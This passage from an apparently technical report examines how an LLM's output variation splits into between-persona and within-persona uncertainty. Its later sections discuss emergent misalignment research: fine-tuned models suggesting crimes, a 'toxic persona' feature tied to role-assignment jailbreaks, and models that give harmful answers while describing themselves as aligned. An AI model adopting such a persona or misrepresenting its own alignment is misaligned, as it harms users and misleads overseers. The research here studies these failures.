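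One experiment by Johnson and colleagues uses pairs of the second sort. An agent crosses a frozen lake on which one patch of ice is unsafe. The experts in the training data always see the patch, but it is hidden from the model half the time. The two demonstrations in each pair share an unsafe patch, which therefore plays the role of the persona. When the patch was hidden, the method accepted only paths around the lake. If the two demonstrations had come from lakes with different unsafe patches, the first would have carried no information about the second. The model would then have had no epistemic uncertainty by this measure, and the method would have had no basis for rejecting the dangerous paths.

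An ordinary language model never trains on labelled pairs, but most of its training text resembles the same-villager case, because consecutive sentences usually have the same author. This is why the model's second answer can depend on its first. The guarantee doesn't carry over, though, because an author's second sentence depends on the first sentence as well as on the author.

### Higher-order calibration

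Pairs determine only the variance of the hidden probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to the whole distribution. Their predictor outputs a mixture of probabilities of a yes, such as "0.9 with weight one half, 0.1 with weight one half", instead of a single probability. It is higher-order calibrated if, in every group of cases that get the same prediction, the true probabilities match the predicted mixture. In this example, half the cases in the group must have a probability of 0.9 and half must have 0.1. Ordinary calibration requires only that the average be right, so predicting 0.5 for every case in the group would pass.

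The main theorem is that if a predictor is higher-order calibrated, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the cases that receive the same prediction. Its epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence between the true distribution for each of these cases and their average distribution. For the villagers, the two values are 0.47 and 0.53 bits, as before. The theorem requires no assumptions about how the world produces the answers, whereas the usual Bayesian guarantees require that the model can represent the true process.

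Nobody can directly observe a villager's probability of saying yes, so the training data contain k independent answers from each villager, a set called a k-snapshot. One answer per villager gives ordinary calibration, and two give the pair method. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many answers per villager. The number of villagers needed to correct an existing model grows exponentially, as the number of possible answers to the power of k. With ten answers per villager, this factor is 1,024 for yes-or-no questions and almost 10 million for a five-point scale.

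The definition also leaves open what a "case" is. If each villager is a case, the calibrated mixture is half 0.9 and half 0.1. If the prompt is the case, the only true probability is 0.5, and the calibrated mixture puts all its weight there. The choice matters when a small model learns from a large one that can answer every question many times, an application that Ahdritz and colleagues suggest. If the large model gets the bare prompt each time, each answer may come from a different persona. The small model would then learn that there is no epistemic uncertainty, and the calibration guarantee would still hold. To learn about personas, it would need several answers from each run of the large model, but later answers in a run might copy earlier ones.

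### Clarifying the prompt

Other methods work on sampled text, without special training data. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a question that may be ambiguous, such as "Who is the president of this country?" A second model writes several clarifications, for example that "this country" means the United States. The model under test then answers each clarified question ten times at temperature 0.5, and the experimenters group the answers by meaning. The entropy of all the answers together, minus the average entropy of the answers to each clarified question, is the mutual information between clarification and answer. A high value means the answer depends on how one reads the question.

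With GPT-3.5, this score ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 72% of the time on a set of factual questions. Guessing would give 50%, and ranking by the entropy of the answers to the original question gave 55%. The figure rose to 90% with clarifications taken from the dataset's own annotations, so the quality of the clarifications was the main limit.

To measure personas, the clarifications would have to describe possible speakers instead of possible meanings, and each speaker would have to be weighted by the probability the model under test gives it. If the second model writes one description of A and one of B, the method gives 0.53 bits of persona uncertainty. But if the model under test gives A a probability of 0.9, the true figure is 0.21 bits. Comparing the rates of yes answers would reveal this error, because the average over the two descriptions is 50%, while the model answers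 yes to the original prompt 82% of the time. The temperature would also have to be 1, because at 0.5 each villager becomes more predictable, and the 0.53 bits would grow to 0.90 if each answer is a single token.

Hou and colleagues also clarified the questions a second time, and the score dropped sharply. The same check would be useful for personas. If a second round of descriptions still changes the answers a lot, each description from the first round covered several speakers.

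Walha and colleagues use the same kind of clarifications but measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups. They turn each answer into an embedding and put the similarity of every pair of answers in a matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix, divided by the number of answers, add up to 1, so one can calculate their entropy as if they were probabilities. If all the answers are identical, one of these values is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is zero. If half the answers are one text and half are another, the entropy is 1 bit when the two texts have a similarity of 0, but 0.81 bits when their similarity is 0.5. Grouping by meaning would count the two texts as either the same or different. As before, the method subtracts the average entropy under a single clarification from the entropy of all the answers.

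Compared with the method from Hou's team, this raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions from 72% to 86% with Phi-4. On factual questions the gain was smaller, from 63% to 69%, and with Llama 4 Maverick it was less than one percentage point (59.5% to 60.4%). Applying this approach to personas would need an embedding trained to recognize authors, like the one Dahiya used.

Vashurin and colleagues add the third part by running several models on every clarification and treating disagreement between the models as epistemic uncertainty. To test the split, they deleted the key information from 1,000 passages and tried to distinguish the damaged passages from the originals. With one set of fine-tuned models, the specification part ranked a damaged passage above an intact one 78% of the time, compared with 54% for the residual part and 52% for the epistemic part. Total uncertainty, measured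 without clarifications, reached 73%, so the gain was modest. The gain was larger on ambiguous factual questions, where the specification part reached 66% and total uncertainty 50%. An experimenter could test a measure of persona uncertainty similarly, by deleting the sentences that identify a story's speaker and checking whether the specification part grows while the others stay the same.

All three clarification methods need a list of possible speakers, so they can't detect a persona that the second model didn't list. As with any described persona, the first model may also never produce the listed speakers on its own.

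### Asking an auxiliary question

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, need no such list. They study prompts that contain worked examples followed by a new case. The hidden variable is the rule behind the examples, which the model must infer. Before the new case, they insert an auxiliary question, and the model predicts the answer to it. They then calculate how uncertain the model would be about the new case after each possible auxiliary answer, and average these entropies:

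$$V_a = \sum_{u} p(u \mid z)\, H(Y \mid u, z)$$

Here z is the auxiliary question and u is an answer to it. One answer can't provide more information than the hidden rule would, so V_a is an upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting V_a from the total entropy gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty. The method tests many auxiliary questions and keeps the one with the lowest V_a, which gives the tightest bounds.

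In the interview, the hidden variable is the villager, and the auxiliary question could be "Do you trust the county's tests?" After either answer, the entropy of the next answer is 0.68 bits. The method would therefore give a lower bound of 0.32 bits on persona uncertainty, while the true figure is 0.53. Two auxiliary questions would raise the lower bound to 0.41 bits. This method is the earlier test with pairs of answers, expressed as entropy, and it works on an open prompt.

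The method also has the same weakness, because its bounds hold only if the answers depend on each other through the hidden variable alone. Jayasekera and colleagues average over shuffled orders of the worked examples and discard any auxiliary question that changes the model's average prediction. Neither precaution would catch the villager who repeats her last answer with probability 0.64, since a single auxiliary answer leaves nothing to shuffle and her average answer stays at 50%. The method would give 0.32 bits for her too, although she is only one person. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that passing their filter doesn't guarantee Bayesian behaviour. Asking what the villager calls the midday meal, as before, would be a better way to isolate personas.

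Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B. On synthetic tasks, the epistemic estimate fell as they added worked examples, while the aleatoric estimate stayed fairly stable. They also used the split to guide a choice between five buttons, one of which paid out more often than the others. An agent should try a button again if it knows little about it, but not merely because the payouts are random. When the best button paid out 80% of the time and the rest 60%, the worst runs lost an average of 0.09 per press if epistemic variance guided exploration and 0.199, almost the maximum of 0.2, if total variance did.

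Results on real questions were mixed. Epistemic uncertainty was better than total uncertainty at detecting questions from an unfamiliar dataset in four of six pairings, but in one of those four it still did worse than guessing.

### Long rollouts

A rollout is a long continuation that the model generates from its own earlier output. Fong, Holmes and Walker showed how to use such sequences to sample a hidden variable, in a method called the martingale posterior. The method starts with the model's predictions rather than a list of possible villagers. The model writes hundreds of answers, each conditioned on the ones before it. If its predictions are coherent, the fraction of yeses settles to a limit, which serves as a random draw of the hidden rate of yes. Repeating the process gives the distribution of rates.

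With personas A and B, about half the runs would settle near 90% and half near 10%. The variance of the fraction across runs directly estimates the variance between personas. The table shows what different speakers would produce in runs of 100 answers.

| Speaker | Fraction of yeses in a run | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Personas A and B | Near 90% or near 10% | 0.161 |
| One undecided villager | Near 50% | 0.003 |
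| One villager who repeats her last answer | Around 50%, with more spread | 0.011 |
| The urn that adds a ball of the same kind | Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 0.085 |

Long rollouts can therefore distinguish the villager who repeats herself from two personas, which pairs of answers can't do. Even 20 answers would be enough, with a variance of 0.16 for the two personas and 0.05 for her. But no test based on one series of yes-or-no answers can distinguish the urn from a range of different speakers.

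The method relies on the model's predictions staying coherent over the whole run, so the violations that Falck and colleagues found matter here. Jayasekera and colleagues add that the Bayesian account can break down over longer stretches of sampling, where rollouts rely on it most. Suppose that after many yeses the model starts saying yes every time. All runs would then end near 0% or 100%, and the variance would approach 0.25. The experimenter would conclude that all the variation lay between personas, when the model had only got stuck repeating an answer.

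For comparison, Jayasekera and colleagues had the language model generate extra examples, then fitted simple statistical models to them to split the uncertainty. The split depended strongly on which statistical model they chose, and the total didn't match the entropy of the language model's own predictions. For the villagers, an experimenter could avoid choosing a statistical model by using the fraction of yeses. But the questions would have to vary enough to keep the language model from falling into a pattern, and each villager would have to be about equally likely to say yes to all of them. The experimenter could also compare the first and second halves of each run. If the first half averages 90% yes and the second half 100%, the language model has drifted.

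### Conflicting labels

These methods use the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" differently. In the standard split, the hidden variable is the model's parameters. Disagreement between models with different parameters is epistemic, and the uncertainty within each model is aleatoric. Hou and colleagues replace the parameters with clarifications of the prompt and reverse the labels. They call disagreement between clarifications aleatoric, because no amount of training would settle an ambiguous question, and treat the remainder as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They admit that this departs from the traditional definition, and Walha and colleagues follow their labeling.

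In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same procedure with the opposite labels. They have a model paraphrase a question, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", and sample answers to every version. They call disagreement between paraphrases epistemic, because a model that represented the meaning correctly would answer all versions alike. They call variation between samples from one wording aleatoric.

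For two datasets, Hou and colleagues produced their "clarifications" by having a model rephrase the question, and their formula would count the disagreement between those versions as aleatoric. This weakens the argument that the two teams are measuring different things because a paraphrase keeps the meaning while a clarification narrows it.

Decoding settings add another conflict. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, generated 100,000 stories with four models and five decoding strategies, and measured how varied the stories for each prompt were. They report that variation between strategies, which they call epistemic, made up 39% to 72% of the total. But a developer can remove this variation by choosing one strategy, without the model learning anything, so in this report's terms it is a decoding artifact. The rest of their total is also unusual,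 because it measures how much the variety of the stories differs from prompt to prompt.

| Source of variation | Epistemic according to | Aleatoric according to |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifications of one prompt | | Hou and colleagues, Walha and colleagues, Vashurin and colleagues |
| Rewordings with the same meaning | Cox and colleagues | Hou and colleagues, by their formula |
| Samples from one fixed wording | Hou and colleagues, Walha and colleagues | Cox and colleagues, Vashurin and colleagues |
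| Decoding strategies | Garces Arias and colleagues | |

Vashurin and colleagues give a good argument against the labels in Hou's method. Even a perfect model of the villagers has 0.47 bits of uncertainty when the prompt identifies the speaker as A, since A says no one time in ten. Hou's method would label this uncertainty epistemic, which wrongly implies that more training could reduce it. The label is right only if the answer is certain once the prompt is clear, as with "What is 2 + 3?" A persona's answers are rarely that certain, so the mistake would be large.

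The numbers are still usable, whatever they are called. If the clarifications describe speakers, the two numbers are the between-persona and within-persona parts of the uncertainty. A reader comparing two papers should look at what the experimenters varied and what they held fixed.

### Naming the sources instead

Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) go further, objecting that the classical definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning" in open-ended, interactive tasks (quoted in Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*). The interview illustrates the problem. Before the first answer, 0.53 bits of the uncertainty about the next answer come from not knowing the speaker. After three yeses, that amount falls to almost zero. The label "irreducible" would be out of date within a few lines, and a chatbot could reduce the uncertainty at any time by asking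 the user a question.

The objection applies to a fixed label for a whole conversation, but not to the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. At any given point in the text, both parts have definite values, and the changes between points are informative. The objection also rules out the common practice of reporting a single "aleatoric" score for a prompt without saying what further context could arrive.

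Taparia and colleagues propose to name the sources of the variation instead, and to vary one at a time:

- For input ambiguity, they reword the question five times and decode greedily.
- For knowledge gaps, they train five slightly different versions of the model on the same data and compare their answers.
- For decoding randomness, they keep the question and the model fixed and sample five answers.

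They calculate the entropy of the answers in each case, after grouping them by meaning. The three scores don't add up to a total, because an ambiguous question also makes the sampled answers more varied. On trivia questions, input ambiguity was the best predictor of wrong answers for Gemma 3 27B, and decoding randomness was the best for Llama 3 8B. The score for knowledge gaps did no better than guessing for either model, which is surprising because trivia questions test factual knowledge. This may be because the five versions of each model were trained on the same data and so probably have mostly the same gaps.

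The persona is not one of these sources, so if the model draws a new villager in every run, that variation falls under decoding randomness, together with each villager's own inconsistency. A developer who followed the advice for that category would adjust the sampling strategy, but adding a sentence that describes the speaker would help more.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) also consider the two classical categories too crude. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, they distinguish four sources of stochasticity: the input, the parameters, the model's distribution over the next token, and the decoding process. This separates the model's own probabilities from decoding artifacts. But the next-token distribution includes both the between-persona and within-persona parts, so one would still have to split it with the methods above.

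*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He et al., 2025) uses a second model to read ten answers to a question and attribute any disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. The answers differed because "in 1920" was ambiguous, not because the model lacked knowledge. To check the second model's verdicts, the researchers clarified the questions and sampled again. The answers became much more consistent where the verdict was ambiguity, but hardly changed where it was missing knowledge.

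One could add "different speakers" to the list of verdicts. The second model would read whole answers, including their tone and vocabulary, so it could detect differences that grouping by meaning discards. It could also attribute ordinary variation to different speakers, so its verdict would be unreliable without a check. The earlier test with a fixed persona and a control passage could provide one.

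## How does fine-tuning change the source of the variation?

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune a base model to make it an assistant, and further fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad code can change the assistant's behaviour again. If the variation in a model's output changes after fine-tuning, comparing samples from before and after may show whether the change is between personas or within them.

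### The same conversations before and after post-training

Kang and colleagues compared base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with the assistant models made from them. Each model wrote eight versions of a person's next message in each conversation. The conversations came from one collection of Reddit threads, two of chats between people and AI systems, and two of dialogues in which one person helps another with a task such as planning a trip.

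They used three main measures:

- Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A model that matched human writing exactly would give human messages and its own messages the same perplexity.
- MAUVE compares a large set of human messages with a large set of model messages. It turns each message into an embedding, sorts all of them into clusters, and checks whether people and the model fill the clusters in the same proportions. The score is close to 1 if they do. It falls if the model misses kinds of message that people write, or writes kinds that people don't.
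- The Vendi score measures how much the eight continuations of one conversation differ in meaning. It is the effective number of different messages, from 1 if they all mean the same to 8 if they are unrelated.

The table gives the results for four of the pairs on Reddit.

| Model | Perplexity of human messages | Perplexity of its own messages | MAUVE | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
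| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant | 23.2 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-24B, assistant | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, assistant | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

Post-training lowered the probability that models assigned to human messages and made the models' own messages more predictable. Across six pairs and five collections, the base model had the higher Vendi score in all 30 comparisons and the higher MAUVE score in 28. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5 models in the restaurant and travel bookings, where even the base models scored 0.62 to 0.71. Base models therefore cover the variety of human messages better, at least in open conversation.

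The Vendi scores probably understate the difference, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before calculating them. If six of eight messages are identical and the other two are unrelated, the score is 2.1 with the duplicates and 3 without them. Assistant models are more likely to produce duplicates, so removing them raises these models' scores more.

The prompts also differed. The base models got only the conversation, ending with the next speaker's name, while the assistant models were told to continue it as the user. Part of the gap may come from that instruction rather than the training.

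### Does more variety mean more personas?

Eight messages can have a high Vendi score without coming from different people. One person could write eight unrelated messages, and so could a model at a temperature of 2. As with the villager, distinguishing a change of persona from chance requires comparing two messages from the same run, but each continuation in this experiment was a single message.

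We also don't know what the right Vendi score would be. Each conversation continued only once in real life, so we can't tell whether eight human replies would score 6.4 or 4. In many of the conversations, the person had already written several messages, which should narrow the posterior over personas. Much of the base models' variety in these cases is therefore probably within-persona variation.

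Some of the base models' variation may be noise. Their own messages on Reddit had 22% to 61% higher perplexity than the human ones, which only loosely fits the "near-parity" that Kang and colleagues describe. The gap was much larger for the Mistral base model in one set of AI chats, where its messages had a perplexity of 9.0, against 3.6 for the human ones. Part of this gap may exist because people reuse wording from earlier in a chat, which makes their messages easy to predict. But improbable tokens sampled by the model would also widen the gap. Kang and colleagues don't report their sampling temperature, so it is hard to tell how much the decoding settings contributed.

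Variety of wording is an even weaker guide. In the same AI chats, the Mistral assistant's continuations shared fewer word sequences with each other than the base model's did, with a Self-BLEU score of 0.06 against 0.09. Yet they were less like the users' writing, with a MAUVE score of 0.62 against 0.97.

MAUVE has a different limitation. It pools one message from every conversation, so it doesn't measure how much a model's replies to the same conversation vary. A model that always gave the same reply to a given conversation could still get a perfect score if each reply was the one the human had written.

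The trip-planning dialogues give a better hint that the speaker had changed. The simulated traveller had a private list of wishes, and in one case the helper opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human and the base model answered that they were fine, while the assistant model asked for recommendations and mentioned outdoor seating and COVID precautions. Across model families, the assistants' messages contained about three to seven times as many of the listed wishes as messages from humans or base models, according to a model that labelled them. The assistants tended to copy the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to count. Still, they kept producing a recognizable type of person who answers a greeting with a list of requirements.

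### How much human variability is left

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models and compared the answers with those of the original human participants. The experiments ask for judgments such as who is to blame for an accident or what a speaker meant. Each model answered each question ten times. In a separate analysis, Wu and colleagues measured how much of the variability among people reappears when a model answers repeatedly at temperature 1:

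| Model | Share of human variability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 14% |
| Claude Opus | 10% |

A low temperature can't explain these figures, though it could partly explain those in the audit of Lithuanian employees. In one experiment, participants and models saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to come from the same rule. Only two of the eleven participants (18%) said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd.

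Even the variation that remains may not come from different personas. In another experiment, participants see pirates walk past a map without picking it up, and rate how much the pirates already knew about the treasure. Humans averaged 82 out of 100. Gemini gave 80 to 85 in some runs and 20 to 30 in others, depending on whether it had read the picture correctly. Someone could easily mistake these two clusters for two personas with different views about pirates.

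The 72% for GPT-5.2 also doesn't show where the variation comes from. The human figure mostly comes from comparing different people, while the model's comes from comparing repeated runs, which could reflect several personas or one persona whose answers vary.

### Fewer personas or steadier ones

Post-training may have caused the narrowing by concentrating the posterior, so that nearly every sample comes from the same persona. Or it may have made each persona more consistent without changing the mix. The villagers illustrate the difference. In the base model, A and B are equally likely, and A says yes 90% of the time while B says yes 10% of the time.

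| Change after training | Variance of one answer | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| A's probability rises to 99% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| A says yes 99% of the time and B 1% | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Concentration lowers the ICC, and greater consistency raises it. Running the pair test on a base model and its assistant version would therefore distinguish the two effects, but neither Kang's nor Wu's experiments included pairs of answers from the same run.

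The size of the narrowing still rules out some explanations. If only one persona remained and it was as changeable as an ordinary person, the model would keep the within-person part of human variability. The published reliability of 0.78 for people who repeat a work questionnaire would put that part at 22%. If all the personas remained but each became perfectly consistent, the model would keep the between-person part, which is the other 78%. All four models keep less than 78%, so steadier personas alone can't account for the narrowing in any of them. Concentration on one ordinary person could account for it in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not by itself in Gemma 4 and Claude Opus, which keep less than 22%.

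This calculation is rough, because a questionnaire about work measures something different from a test of intuitions about pirates. It also treats Wu's "variability" as a variance. If Wu's figure is a standard deviation, the four shares of variance are 52%, 14%, 2% and 1%, and only GPT-5.2 stays above 22%. Either way, the narrowest models vary less than one typical person would. But the remaining persona may not be typical. A confident expert gives the same answer every time, and developers train the Assistant to be something like a confident expert. If fine-tuning picks out an unusually consistent persona, that is still concentration, and it wouldn't require any change in the other personas.

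Three findings fit concentration well. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how far they are in their default Assistant mode. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant end of this direction makes the models more likely to identify as someone else, so the other personas are still available. Marks and colleagues add that the base models already have the same direction, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

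Assistant models also retain information about human variety that doesn't show up in their samples. In text experiments, Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to state how people's answers would be distributed. The median distance between the stated and human distributions was 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead sampled ten answers from the model, the median distance was 0.29. Even a perfect model would show some distance with only ten answers, but for most questions it would be much smaller. This fits a single Assistant persona that knows how other people tend to answer.

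Kang and colleagues found something similar when they had an assistant model choose among messages written by a base model. On Reddit, the MAUVE score was 0.93 and the Vendi score 5.4 when Qwen3-14B chose among the Mistral base model's messages, compared with 0.73 and 3.1 when it chose among its own. The assistant could pick out fitting, humanlike messages that it would rarely have written itself.

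Answers from described personas suggest that training did more than make the Assistant the default. If that were its only effect, a prompt describing a factory worker should produce answers that vary as much as the base model's. But in the Lithuanian audit, repeated answers for one employee varied far less than employees' answers do. Either each persona has become steadier, or each description now leads to one typical person instead of a range of people. Running the same profiles through a base model and its assistant version, with several questions per run, would help distinguish these explanations. I don't think the current evidence rules out either one, and both can occur together, but concentration on one typical person has more direct support.

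### When narrow training brings out a villain

Post-training makes samples more alike, but later fine-tuning can make them differ again. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice, for example, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Other samples from such models are often harmless, which raises the question of whether the malicious ones come from a second persona.

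*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for one inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each active on only a few kinds of text. The search had three steps:

1. Measure the activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 most promising ones whose activity rose.
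2. Add each of these features to the original model's activity, and subtract it from that of the misaligned models, to see whether it causes the bad behaviour.
3. Read the texts on which the ten most effective features are most active.

The most effective feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a character. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

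The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. They began to misbehave in the tests only when the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. A persona whose probability has risen, but not enough to appear in the samples, would produce this pattern.

There seems to be more than one misaligned persona. Several of the other effective features were related to sarcasm. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for satire and sarcastic fiction, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice.

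These results show that the features influence behaviour, but not that they switch on only in some samples. The main comparison averages a feature's activity over a model's answers. An average of 0.2 could mean an activity of 1 in a fifth of the samples and 0 in the rest, as with a second persona that appears only sometimes, or 0.2 in all of them, as with one persona that has become a little nastier.

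### Reweighting the Assistant

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a reweighting of the possible Assistants. In their account, training a model on insecure code gives more weight to malicious Assistants, because writing such code is evidence of malice. The same reasoning also covers models trained to use archaic names for birds, which may state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

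Their best evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which the training examples contain the same insecure code but the user explicitly asks for it. The resulting model doesn't become broadly misaligned. A user who asks for insecure code and gets it learns nothing bad about the programmer, and that difference seems to affect the result of training even though the code is identical.

If training followed Bayes' rule exactly, though, it would leave no mixture to observe. If a malicious Assistant were only 1% more likely than an ordinary one to write each of 6,000 insecure answers, the odds in its favour would grow by a factor of more than 10²⁵, and it would appear in practically every sample. A mixture could remain because real training takes small steps and may stop long before reaching that point. It could also remain because several kinds of Assistant explain the code equally well, such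 as a saboteur and a careless programmer who is otherwise friendly. Both would then keep some probability, and only the saboteur's samples would be harmful.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If a second persona writes the harmful answers, we might expect it to describe itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, using versions of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct that they had fine-tuned on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each version 350 sensitive questions and had a judge model rate the answers. In a separate task, each version read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and chose which one it resembled.

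| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Description chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | Misaligned, 96–100% of the time |
| Insecure code | 65% | Aligned, every time |
| Legal data | 92% | Aligned, every time |
| Security data | 97% | Aligned, every time |

The models also had to pick their own answer to a question from a pair. The version trained on risky financial advice recognized 99% of its very harmful answers. The insecure-code version chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% when it was very harmful. Tests with Llama 3.1 70B gave the same two groups, though less sharply divided.

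Weckauff and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on different data produces different variants of the misaligned persona, some of which don't affect how the model describes itself. This counts against the idea that the same existing persona takes over whenever a model learns something harmful. In a preliminary analysis of internal activity, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment. This is weak evidence that the two traits vary separately, because both directions can still be active at the same time.

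A mixture of the ordinary Assistant and a malicious persona could produce the same results. Every version gave harmful answers to more questions in ten runs than in one, so answers to the same question vary between runs. Asking the model which system it resembles may favour the ordinary Assistant, which would then describe itself as aligned and disown what the malicious persona wrote. The malicious persona could also be answering the question and lying.

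The counting method also makes a rare persona easy to miss. According to the appendix, each version answered each of 150 comparisons ten times and the reported choice is the majority answer, although the main text refers to individual runs. If a malicious persona appeared in 10% of runs and always chose the misaligned description, that choice would almost never be the majority. At 30%, it would be the majority in about seven of the 150 comparisons. For comparison, if all questions carry the same risk, a harmful answer in 10% of runs is enough to produce the 65% for insecure code, and about 30% is enough to produce the 97% for security data. Majority votes are therefore a poor way to look for a second persona, and the ten separate answers would be more informative.

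### Do the personas themselves break down?

A fine-tuned model could also misbehave because it has become worse at keeping any persona consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes this explanation alongside reweighting. Its questionnaire experiment used 100 described personas and collected ten answers to each of 30 items. It compared four original models with versions trained on insecure code and, as a benign control, versions trained the same way on secure code.

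The two scores mentioned at the start of this report have simple definitions:

$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\operatorname{SD}_p(\mu_{pq}), \qquad R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}, \qquad \bar{\sigma} = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}$$

Here μ is the average and σ the standard deviation of a persona p's repeated answers to an item q. P is the set of personas and Q the set of items. Susceptibility, S, measures how far apart the personas' average answers are. Robustness, R, is 1 divided by the typical spread of a persona's repeated answers to an item, so it is high when each persona gives similar answers each time.

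After insecure-code training, susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. Robustness is the inverse of the spread within a persona, so that spread grew to about four times its original size. The ICC would therefore fall. If 1% of the variance had been within personas before training, about 5% would be afterwards.

Robustness also fell by 60% in the control, meaning the spread grew to 2.5 times the original. Most of the loss therefore does not come from harmful content. The insecure versions still lost more robustness than the controls in all four model families, and their spread was about 1.6 times as large. When a control's answers varied, they differed by only one point on the six-point scale about two thirds of the time. The insecure versions' answers more often differed by two or more. In GPT-4o, ratings for the same persona and item were at least four points apart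 in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure training, 2 after secure training, and none before fine-tuning.

The rise in susceptibility counts against the explanation that a single villain took over all the personas, since that would make their answers more alike. The answers moved towards the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, the share of extreme ratings rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% in the control. When asked to play toxic characters, the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness, whereas most insecure versions rated both highly. The damage was also not general, since the insecure versions had no detectable loss on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly in a task that only required looking up numbers in a table.

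The sampling temperature of 0.1 makes the robustness figures much harder to interpret. This setting raises each probability to the tenth power, which hides most variation unless two ratings are almost equally likely. Take a persona that chooses between two neighbouring ratings:

| Model's own probabilities | Spread at temperature 1 | Spread at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.46 | 0.01 |
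| 55% and 45% | 0.50 | 0.32 |

A change that increases the real spread by 9% would increase the measured spread more than twentyfold. The spread of the samples at temperature 0.1 did grow fourfold, but this doesn't mean the personas became four times as variable in the model's own probabilities.

At the same setting, a rare second persona would almost never show up in the ratings. If a villain had a 10% chance of supplying the rating and the described persona always gave a different one, the villain's rating would appear about three times in ten billion samples. The four-point jumps must therefore come from ratings with similar probabilities. They could reflect two personas that are about equally likely, or one persona whose preferences between ratings have weakened, and single ratings from separate runs can't distinguish these two explanations.

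### Looking for the second persona in the same run

A more direct test would be to ask a fine-tuned model two unrelated questions in one conversation, at temperature 1. Suppose 20% of its answers are harmful. If a single persona gives harmful answers at random, both answers will be harmful in 4% of conversations. If a second persona appears in 20% of conversations and always gives harmful answers, both will be harmful in 20% of conversations.

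A harmful first answer could also lead the model to copy its tone. To estimate this effect, the experimenter could insert the same harmful answers into conversations with the original model and measure how often its next answer is harmful. This would probably overestimate copying, because the original model may also infer from those answers that the speaker is malicious. Asking the model to choose between the two self-descriptions at the end of each conversation would help distinguish copying from a change in persona, because a persona that misbehaves and knows it should choose differently from the ordinary Assistant.

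Measuring the toxic persona feature in each run could provide a further check. Before the first token of the answer, its activity is the same in every run because the text is the same. If it then splits into high and low values within a sentence or so, and the runs with high values also give harmful answers to the second question, a second persona becomes the most likely explanation. If it rises equally in all runs, the harmful answers probably come from a single persona that has changed.
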